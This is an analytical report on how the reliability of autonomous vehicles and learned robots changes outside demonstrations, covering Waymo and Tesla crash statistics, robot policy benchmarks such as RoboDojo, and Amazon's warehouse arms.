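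They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers conceal. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive.

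The 68% reduction varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the company had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and that an average human driver would have had about two reportable crashes over that distance. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the average for each whole urban area and did not adjust for the streets it used most. This probably explains part of the weaker result in San Francisco, where Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes.

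The study still depended on Waymo for mileage and on operators for descriptions of their crashes. Jang found that these descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form. For example, in nearly half of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and made the crash seem too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have counted too few of Waymo's reportable crashes. Even if they missed half, the true rate would still be about 37% below that of human drivers.

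In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman thinks every crash should count, because a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect might often be hit from behind without ever being at fault. Teoh and colleagues found, however, that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter examined 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or open an airbag. In one, an SUV driver tried to go around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

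Waymo's early record predicted its later one well. Jang cites a study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. The reduction is now 82% over 38 times that distance, although Waymo has since refined its benchmark and moved into harder areas. This supports the view that engineers can forecast safety from measurements, at least once the cars run without a human driver. It doesn't fit the idea that reliability steadily gains nines (99%, then 99.9%, and so on), because the fleet's rate of injury crashes relative to human drivers has hardly changed.

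### Why 271 million miles does not meet the RAND test

Waymo's total almost equals the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show that its death rate is no worse than human drivers'. But their calculation assumes a fleet that has no deaths, runs the same system throughout and drives on the full range of American roads. Waymo's public comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category and leaves out freeways. The company also changed its software and cars repeatedly, and drove more than a third of the miles in the first half of 2026.

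An insurer has to decide how well past miles predict the risk of newer driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a change in the risk. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own record rather than to the average of all the cities. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the best-documented city's record received less than half the weight. A company entering Miami or Boston would have no local record.

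Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo needs far fewer miles to compare its record on them with that of human drivers. Its few million miles in Atlanta are still too few. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had had no serious-injury crashes there, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. By the end of June the expected number had risen to 1.9, but an average human driver would still have had none about 15% of the time.

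### Faults that appeared only at scale

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

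A more ordinary fault was failing to stop for school buses. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded at least 19 occasions when Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped bus, and that December the company recalled the software on about 3,000 cars. In a separate case, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The cars have also had trouble with flooded roads, emergency vehicles and freeway construction zones. California barred them from its freeways because of the problems with emergency vehicles and construction zones.

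Small tests were unlikely to find such faults. A fault that occurs once every million miles had about a 6% chance of appearing in the 65,000 driverless miles before Waymo's public launch around Phoenix. The fleet now drives more than four million miles a week, so the same fault would appear about four times a week. Sceptics call these rare problems the long tail, and they include situations that every learner driver knows, such as a stopped school bus.

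Most of these faults hardly affect the crash figures. A car that illegally passes a school bus adds nothing to the injury rate unless it hits a child, and a car stuck at a dark junction may block a fire engine without touching anyone. Waymo can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break traffic laws that most drivers obey. People who judge its readiness by crashes will reach a different conclusion from a fire chief or a school superintendent.

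The power cut also shows a weakness in counting failures per mile. Reliability calculations based on nines usually treat failures as independent. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but the cars in a fleet share one version of the software and one team of remote workers, so a single event can stop hundreds of them at once.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo can't determine how to proceed, it sends camera images and a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any moment, each covering about 43 cars.

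Staffing is only an indirect guide to how often the cars ask for help, and federal crash data add little. The reporting form has a single code for remote staff, whether they drive the car or advise it, and companies fill in the form differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, while Cruise always entered a remote operator.

An average hides the periods when cars need the most help. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes during a power cut, and each request for help takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. The cars reach 500 junctions a minute, and 70 workers can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars request help at one junction in ten, the workers can keep up. If they request it at one in three, 167 requests arrive every minute, and the queue grows until the company takes cars off the road. A demonstration with only a few cars would not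 reveal this threshold.

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's service in Austin started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in each, and its early record was poor. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate by Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash, even though the employee was there to prevent some of the crashes. The comparison is harsh because in two of the crashes the car backed into something at one or two miles an hour, which a human driver would seldom report.

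Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but the service expanded more slowly than Elon Musk had promised. According to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Musk had said it would be available to half the American population by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often just their outlying areas. Customers had ridden 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor. Musk gave safety as the reason for caution, telling analysts, "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news," according to a transcript published by AllMind.

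Tesla's Robotaxis had driven more than a million driverless miles by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla was then running cars without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but California's rules still required monitors in the San Francisco Bay Area. On the same day, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, two-seat cars designed without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The driverless total had reached nearly two million miles by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

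### What "zero notable incidents" showed

In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports. Suppose "notable" means a crash in which somebody is hurt. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, an average human driver would expect

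0.38 × 3.77 = 1.4 injury crashes

over that distance. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e^(−1.4), or about 24%. The table repeats the calculation for a safer driver and a more dangerous one.

| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as Waymo | 0.67 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Average human | 3.77 | 1.4 | 24% |
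| Twice the average human rate | 7.54 | 2.9 | 6% |

The clean record was good evidence that the car was not as dangerous as the most dangerous driver in the table. It was only weak evidence that the car was as safe as Waymo rather than an average human driver, because a car as safe as Waymo was about three times as likely as an average driver to produce such a record. If "notable" meant a serious injury, the record provided almost no evidence of safety, because an average driver would go that far without one about 92% of the time.

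Tesla's claim also depended on that word. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a tally of federal reports by a critic of Tesla, lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so at least six happened before Tesla made its claim.

### Tesla's crashes up to September

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes by the end of September, including nine in August and six in September. Comparing these counts with Tesla's announced mileage gives a rough trend, because Tesla announces its mileage only occasionally and the dates don't exactly match.

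| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles added | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to late July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 |
| August | about 620,000 | 9 | 69,000 |
| September | nearly 1 million | 6 | about 160,000 |

Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles. For the driverless cars, the totals suggest that crashes rose more slowly than miles, though six crashes are too few to be sure and companies sometimes file reports late. Over the whole period, Tesla had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, compared with about 5.6 for Waymo based on Jang's figures. The comparison is rough because the reporting rules changed in June 2025 and the two fleets drive in different places, but a twofold gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

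Tesla does better on injuries. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone, who needed hospital treatment. An average human driver would have about 7.5 injury crashes in two million miles, and the chance of having one or none would be less than 1%. That chance rises to about 10% if the areas Tesla serves are as easy as Phoenix, where the benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's cars may also have driven many of their miles with no passengers to injure. The evidence so far suggests that they injure people less often than average human drivers do, contrary to Motorhead's headline, but it is far too limited to show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

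Motorhead found that a remote operator was driving in five of the crashes, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that one of Tesla's crash filings was formally classified as a remote operator collision, and that crash is probably one of Motorhead's five. By Motorhead's count, none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a person driving remotely at the time.

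Tesla's service uses remote driving, while Waymo's uses remote advice. Tesla's driverless miles therefore include some that a person drove remotely, and Tesla has not said how many. Remote driving does not necessarily make the service unsafe or disqualify the cars from Level 4 on the SAE scale.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, with answers due by 30 October. The agency is also reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones. The petition would cover about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. Cybercabs were in eight crashes in their first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. No separate mileage is available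 for Cybercabs, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data for researchers to calculate its crash rate. Amazon's Zoox, which carries passengers in purpose-built cars without a steering wheel, had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable. Without knowing how far the cars drove, we can't tell whether that number is high or low.

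Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares kinds of crash instead of crash rates. In rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were struck themselves, whereas human drivers do each equally often. The ratio was still about a seventh when Jang excluded Waymo, but that estimate was much less certain because few crashes remained. Other developers' cars may therefore also be good at not hitting the car ahead, but this comparison can't show whether they crash more or less often overall.

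In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by late October 2025, about as many as Waymo was giving each week that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there. These services are evidence that several companies have moved from demonstration to deployment, but the American data do not include their crashes in China, so the comparisons above do not cover them.

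### What more miles from Tesla would settle

Musk said in July that Tesla's robotaxi miles were growing by more than 10% a week. If Tesla's total driverless miles grew 10% a week from two million at the end of September, they would pass ten million in late January 2027 and 50 million in late May. The table shows how many crashes to expect by then.

| Driverless miles | Injury crashes, average human | Injury crashes, Waymo's rate | Serious crashes, average human | Serious crashes, Waymo's rate |
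|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 10 million | 38 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 million | 189 | 34 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

Ten million miles would be enough to clearly distinguish a car as safe as Waymo's from an average human driver. It would not be enough to reliably distinguish Waymo's injury crash rate from one twice as high, because chance could hide the difference between seven crashes and 13. Fifty million miles would be enough to tell those rates apart and to show whether Tesla avoids serious injuries. Neither distance would be enough to learn much about deaths, since human drivers have about one every 90 million miles.

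A good record for Tesla's robotaxis over 50 million miles would be the strongest evidence yet for the end-to-end view. They run a modified version of the driver-assistance software in Tesla's ordinary cars, so success would contradict Waymo's claim that improving driver assistance won't lead to driverless cars. It would also count against Waymo's insistence on lidar and radar, which Tesla's cars lack. A bad record would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the driving model, the cameras or removing the monitors too early.

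It would still be unclear how much time Tesla's approach had saved. Tesla took more than nine years to get from its staged 2016 video to its first driverless rides, longer than the eight that Waymo needed. Supporters of end-to-end learning would count from early 2024, when Tesla rebuilt its driver assistance around a single network, which gives about two years. But by then Tesla had a large fleet, years of recorded driving and an engineering team that had already worked through many failures, so a newcomer starting today would probably take longer.

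Tesla has not published these miles by city or said how many of them its remote staff drove, and outsiders cannot judge them properly without both figures.

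## How robot success rates change outside the laboratory

Driverless cars now cover enough miles for researchers to count their crashes. Developers of learned robots rarely have a comparable record. They typically run a policy ten or twenty times on each task, in a room they have set up, and publish the success rate. Anyone who wants to use the robot needs to know whether it would do as well in a different room with different objects.

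### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA organised its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear accident to advance robots that could work in disaster areas. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) describes the final round, in which 23 teams competed for $3.5 million. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. It ran on its own power and had a severely degraded communications link. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum attributes part of its success to the wheels on its knees.

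Human operators did much of the robots' work. The research institute IHMC, whose team came second, says in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) that its operators controlled the robot closely throughout. It estimates that a person could finish the same course in under five minutes.

Robots had trouble in conditions their operators had not practised, even with a person in control. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by another finalist, describes a robot that got caught on debris and whose motors overheated while the crew tried to free it. Four years after the contest, engineers tested NASA's Valkyrie humanoid for bomb disposal. It succeeded in 19 of 33 timed runs and fell in ten, according to *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019). IHMC's current humanoid can go through doors by itself in tens of seconds,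 but progressing from the remotely controlled version took 11 years of research.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

In October 2019 OpenAI released an unedited video of a human-like robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. OpenAI had trained the hand's policy entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The engineers varied the simulated cube's size, mass and friction, and a program widened the variation whenever the policy performed well. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) presented this as laying a foundation for general-purpose robots. It reported success rates of 60% for scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest, which took 26.

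*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that these rates came from ten attempts at one fixed sequence. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The cube also contained sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it did not complete the full sequence in any of ten attempts.

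The paper includes a rare comparison of the same policies in simulation and on the real hand. The comparison used an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to up to 50 target positions in a row.

| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, tested again for the 2019 paper | 33.8 | 4.0 |
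| New policy, variation set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, variation widened automatically | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| The automatic method, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two new policies in the third and fourth rows had the same amount of training and scored almost equally in simulation, but one did five times as well on the real hand. The earlier policy lost most of its ability when the same laboratory tested it again, although the policy itself had not changed. OpenAI's researchers thought this was because they had since altered the hand and the simulator.

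OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later said this was because other fields had much more data, according to VentureBeat. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt the team in 2024 and dissolved it again in November 2026. OpenAI moved the researchers to its main research group because its general-purpose models had begun to control robots directly. The company is also developing a humanoid robot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate publicly in 2027.

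### Vision-language-action models

Most of the recent progress, which Zaremba had thought impossible without data, has come from vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model and train it on recordings of robots, many of them made by people guiding the robot's arms. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements the person chose. Developers usually finish by training the model on demonstrations of the particular task on the particular robot. Because the model learns by imitation, small errors can compound, as they do in self-driving cars.

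Broad training should help a model handle objects that were not in its final demonstrations. *DAM-VLA* (2026) tested this on a real pick-and-place task. The familiar trials varied the lighting and the objects' positions within the range of the training data, while the unfamiliar ones added new objects, backgrounds and distractions.

| Model | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes | Failures per 100 attempts |
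|---|---|---|---|
| DAM-VLA | 91.4% | 82.2% | 9, rising to 18 |
| CogACT | 65.7% | 60.0% | 34, rising to 40 |

DAM-VLA's success rate fell by nine percentage points, which doubled its failure rate. A drop of a few points increases the failure rate by a larger proportion for a policy that does well in the laboratory, because it fails less often to begin with.

A stranger's kitchen would differ from the laboratory in several ways. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position, the wording of instructions, the starting positions of robot and objects, and table height. Five versions of each already make 625 combinations. The researchers ran more than 700 real trials on each of three tasks to develop a method for choosing the most informative combinations to test. Few developers could run that many trials for every task.

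### Ten steps at 95%

If the box-packing robot described earlier succeeded at each of its ten steps 95% of the time instead of 99%, it would complete the whole job

0.95^10 = 0.60

or 60% of the time. To reach 99% for the job, it would need a success rate per step of 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9%. Its failures per step would have to fall from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold cut.

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step job |
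|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The cube hand needed 43 moves to complete the hardest sequence, counting face rotations and flips of the whole cube. If every move were equally reliable, its 20% success rate would mean that each move succeeded about 96% of the time.

Some researchers score robots on each step of a task, and readers can easily mistake that score for the success rate on the whole task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives a robot a third of a point for each of three steps in clearing a table. Its model, VLAct, scored 86.6% over ten trials, so it completed 26 of 30 steps. The four missed steps could have been spread over two, three, or four trials, so VLAct cleared the whole table in six to eight of the ten trials. The baseline model scored 73.3%, so it could have cleared the whole table in anywhere from two to seven trials.

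### How laboratory tests mislead

Robot policies are commonly tested with ten trials per task, which makes comparisons unreliable. If two policies each succeed half the time and each gets ten trials, one will look at least 20 percentage points better in about half of such comparisons, and at least 30 points better in about a quarter. More trials would help, but *X2Real* (2026) points out that researchers have few robots and test rooms, and that hardware and procedures vary between institutions.

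A single success is also an unreliable guide to the next attempt. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) lists individual trials on tasks that differed from the training data. One set had ten tasks with five numbered trials each, and the researchers ran it three times, with overall success rates of 26%, 28% and 34%. The robot succeeded in 13 of the 50 trials in the first run, but only seven of those succeeded again in both later runs. If each numbered trial used the same arrangement every time, as seems likely in a benchmark designed to be reproducible, a filmed success had only about an even chance of being repeated in both later runs.

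Popular clips of robots can hide earlier attempts, as Tesla's 2016 video did. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee's post about a cheap robot arm painting the Golden Gate Bridge went viral. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model OpenAI had just released, controlled the arm. Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the impressive result came after five iterations.

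People also reset the scene between trials, so a robot never has to start from the mess it made in the last one. OpenAI counted a dropped cube as a failure, but noted that someone could put the cube back in the hand and let it continue. If the company had counted attempts with this help as successes, the hand's success rate would have been much higher.

Even an honestly reported success rate depends on how success is defined. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by a joint research team, describes a simulated task in which bacon counts as cooked once it has been hot enough, even if it then burns, and the robot need not turn off the stove. The team also ran GPT-6-Astra in a simulated flat where time kept passing while it thought. The model left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. The door was closed by the end, so a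 check of the final state would have missed the mistake.

### The same tasks for every policy

Comparisons of robot models are fairer when the models are prepared the same way and tested on the same tasks. *LM-X* (2026) describes a test of three models on seven real tasks, in which each model got the same demonstrations and 20 trials per task. LM-X succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. LM-X's developers ran the test themselves, and all three models had been trained on the tasks.

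*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark whose rankings are maintained by a non-profit foundation, gives much lower figures. It sets 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, with standard hardware, lighting and resets, and compares 30 policies. Some of the simulated scenes contain up to 25 irrelevant objects. A version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo's own data had a success rate of 6.9% on the simulated tasks. The same model family scored 36% on another test, and neither figure would reliably predict its success rate in a third setting.

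*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, before any adaptation to robots, averaged 22.48% over 2,100 RoboDojo trials, higher than all 40 specialised public policies. Its score rose to 81.9% after the team let it study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

The same team also used the model to control eight real robots without demonstrations, normally allowing an hour per trial.

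| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

A simulated robot can keep trying after a mistake without consequence, but two of one real arm's three attempts to insert a plug ended in a collision fault. Another robot tried twice to collect flowers, and both attempts ended when its torso overheated. Overheated motors had also added to the NimbRo team's problems in 2015.

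Simulators also usually pause while the model computes its response. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. A real robot would have fallen over in that time unless another controller kept it upright.

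Simulation may still be good enough to rank policies. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that results on its 120 simulated tasks correlate with real-world benchmarks. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at many sites instead compare pairs of policies on real robots. Both methods can identify the better policy, but a buyer also needs to know how often that policy fails.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such results into an index. Playground, which sells evaluations, found that the share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in three months. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

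These figures fit the view that people can forecast readiness from measured progress. Playground calculates that the model would finish about nine in ten of those tasks within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. As with Waymo's disengagements, the forecast depends almost entirely on the growth rate assumed. Sceptics can also point out that even the faster forecast would bring the robots only to about 90% success, the first "nine" of reliability.

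### Noticing failures in time

Robots do not need a 99.9% success rate at every step if they can notice a failure and try again. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time will complete all ten about 60% of the time. Allowing it to retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, raises that to about 98%.

| Share of failed steps the robot notices | Success per step, with a retry | Success on the ten-step job |
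|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 93% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Current models don't reliably detect failures. In one RoboDojo task, Astra treated a mug as hanging on its peg because the two overlapped in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. The joint team cites research in which models that judge success from images reached at most 60% balanced accuracy on delicate assembly, where guessing would give 50%. A robot also can't fix some failures, such as spilling a drink, by trying again.

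In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Agia (2026) developed monitors that run alongside a policy and need no recordings of failures. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. One monitor measures how much the overlapping parts differ, because a policy whose plans keep changing is probably about to fail. A policy's plans can also be consistent but wrong, so a vision-language model checks whether the task is progressing. Agia tested the monitors on a real robot doing jobs such as tucking in a chair.

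Another part of the thesis covers planning for long tasks. The easiest way for a robot to pick up a cup may be by the rim, but it may then be unable to pour from it. Agia's planner estimates the chance of success at every step and chooses the actions that maximise the product of these chances over the whole sequence, instead of the best action for each step alone.

A separate checker can also stop a bad movement before the robot makes it. The joint team had Astra accept, change or reject the movements that π0.5 proposed. This raised success on RoboDojo to 25.8%, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 alone and 15.6% for Astra alone. The result supports Waymo's view that a learned driver needs a separate check, although this checker was also a large learned model.

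Robots can also learn from their past attempts. Agia used a policy's successes and failures to trace which training demonstrations had helped or harmed it, so that engineers could choose better data. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has language models practise each task five times with a simulated humanoid and keep only their own notes and code. The models are then tested in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting to see whether the practice carries over to new places, though a real robot could not practise as freely.

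### Whether more data helps in new places

Supporters of end-to-end learning expect robots to fail less often in new places as training data grows. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot recordings. It succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. This was 10.8 points above the previous best and cut the failure rate by about a fifth. The largest gains were on combinations of tasks that were absent from its training. The earlier models differed in more than the amount of data, so the gain can't all be credited to the 100,000 hours.

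VLAct provides better evidence on real robots, because its developers compared it with a baseline that lacked its additional pretraining. On short, familiar tasks, the pretraining cut the failure rate from 22.5% to 7.5%. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, it cut the share of failed steps from 52.5% to 17.5%. Failures fell to a third in both cases, as one would expect if many rare faults came from a few underlying weaknesses, as in the hopeful reading of System B. But the tests were small, and the two sets of tasks differed. VLAct's developers also attribute the improvement to the way they pretrained the model, not just to more data.

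General-purpose models may be the strongest evidence that broad training helps, since Astra outperformed policies trained on robot demonstrations. But Playground found that the newest models control robots much better than their coding ability and general intelligence would predict, and believes that their developers fine-tuned them for robots. If so, some of the recent improvement came from training on robot tasks and may not carry over to tasks the developers left out.

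## Which warehouse and humanoid robots moved from demonstration to paid work

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in a laboratory is not reliable enough to drive a taxi, but warehouses already use robot arms with similar success rates because most of their failures only waste a few seconds or drop a parcel. Amazon's work to move such robots from demonstrations to daily use has a long public record. The company ran open contests from 2015 to 2017, and its engineers later published results from its own buildings.

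### From Amazon's contests to its warehouses

Amazon's contests asked teams to build robots that could take assorted products off shelves or out of boxes. A person can do a harder version of the job about 400 times an hour with very few errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). The best robot of 2015 managed about 30 picks an hour and failed 16% of the time. The 2016 winner, from Delft in the Netherlands, reached about 100 an hour. The 2017 winner, an Australian robot called Cartman, was the only entry to pick every available item ordered in the final. In a 7.2-hour run, it succeeded on 622 of 863 grasps (72%), according to *Cartman* (2017).

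*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) also expressed confidence that robots were "getting there" at stowing (putting products away on shelves), but it described picking from clutter as an open problem. Stowing did advance first. By 2025 Amazon had a stowing robot that nearly matched human speed, while its picking robot still handed many jobs back to people.

Sealed parcels were easier for robots to handle than loose products. Amazon's Robin arms lift parcels from a pile with suction cups and set them on small mobile robots. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handled up to six million parcels a day and more than two billion in total. About 94% of picks succeeded in the production data behind *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*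 (2023). In a test of about 1.16 million picks per method, a model trained on past picks raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). At the higher rate, moving six million parcels a day would still involve about 400,000 failed attempts. Amazon can tolerate these failures because a parcel the arm fails to lift usually stays in the pile, and the arm can try again.

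Stowing is harder because Amazon keeps products in fabric shelving units whose bins have elastic bands across the front, and the robot has to open the bands and often push other items aside. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot, later named Vulcan, that did this more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse. People checked the results of 100,000 attempts.

| Result of an attempt | Share | Consequence |
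|---|---|---|
| Item goes in correctly | 85.9% | None |
| Item doesn't go in, but the robot keeps hold of it | 9.3% | About 19 seconds lost; the robot tries again later |
| An item falls to the floor | 3.8% | Somebody has to pick it up |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | Possible trouble when the shelves move |
| An item is damaged | 0.24% | Amazon loses the goods |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics says Vulcan can run 20 hours a day. At 224 items an hour, it would stow about 4,500 items in that time, more than twice what a person stows in an eight-hour shift. The failure rate hardly affects this comparison, because most failures leave the item in the robot's grip. Hudson and colleagues were much stricter about damage, because they thought anything above a very low damage rate could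 make the system commercially unviable.

The robot also has some of the advantages of a demonstration. A person checks each item, keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids, and supplies three robots. Each robot chooses among up to 32 waiting items and up to 52 bins, so it can postpone difficult matches. The 2015 contestants could not choose which products Amazon ordered, but they faced only tens of different products, while the warehouse holds more than a million.

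Vulcan's picking robot has less freedom because it must retrieve the particular item a customer ordered. In early 2025 Amazon's software sent it 6,561 requests already screened as suitable. The robot attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but 71.5% of the requests. A demonstration video made up of attempts would show the 90.9% success rate. In about 19% of the requests, the robot could not deal with the bands or find a safe way to take the item. Mobile robots then had to carry the whole shelving unit to a person at another station, which adds traffic to the floor. Amazon's engineers want better screening so that fewer unsuitable requests reach the robot.

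### How far the robots have spread

By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but Huxiu reports that only a few thousand were arms that handle goods. Most of the others carry things. Amazon got that technology in 2012 by buying Kiva, whose machines lift a shelving unit from below and bring it to a worker. A person still did the hardest part of the job, which was deciding how to grip each book or bottle.

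According to Digital Commerce 360, Amazon said its Vulcan robot could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to its staff's. That could be less than 75% of the work if the remaining types are popular or slow to handle. By then, Vulcan had processed about half a million orders at two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg. Amazon's staff stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand, or about half a million items every 20 minutes.

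Hogg (2025) reported plans for more Vulcan robots in America and Germany in 2026, followed by a worldwide rollout. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, expected wider use in 2027. The rollout seems to have gone more slowly than planned, though Amazon expected to more than double its total number of robot arms during 2026. Parness said he doesn't believe in "100% automation," according to Barchart.

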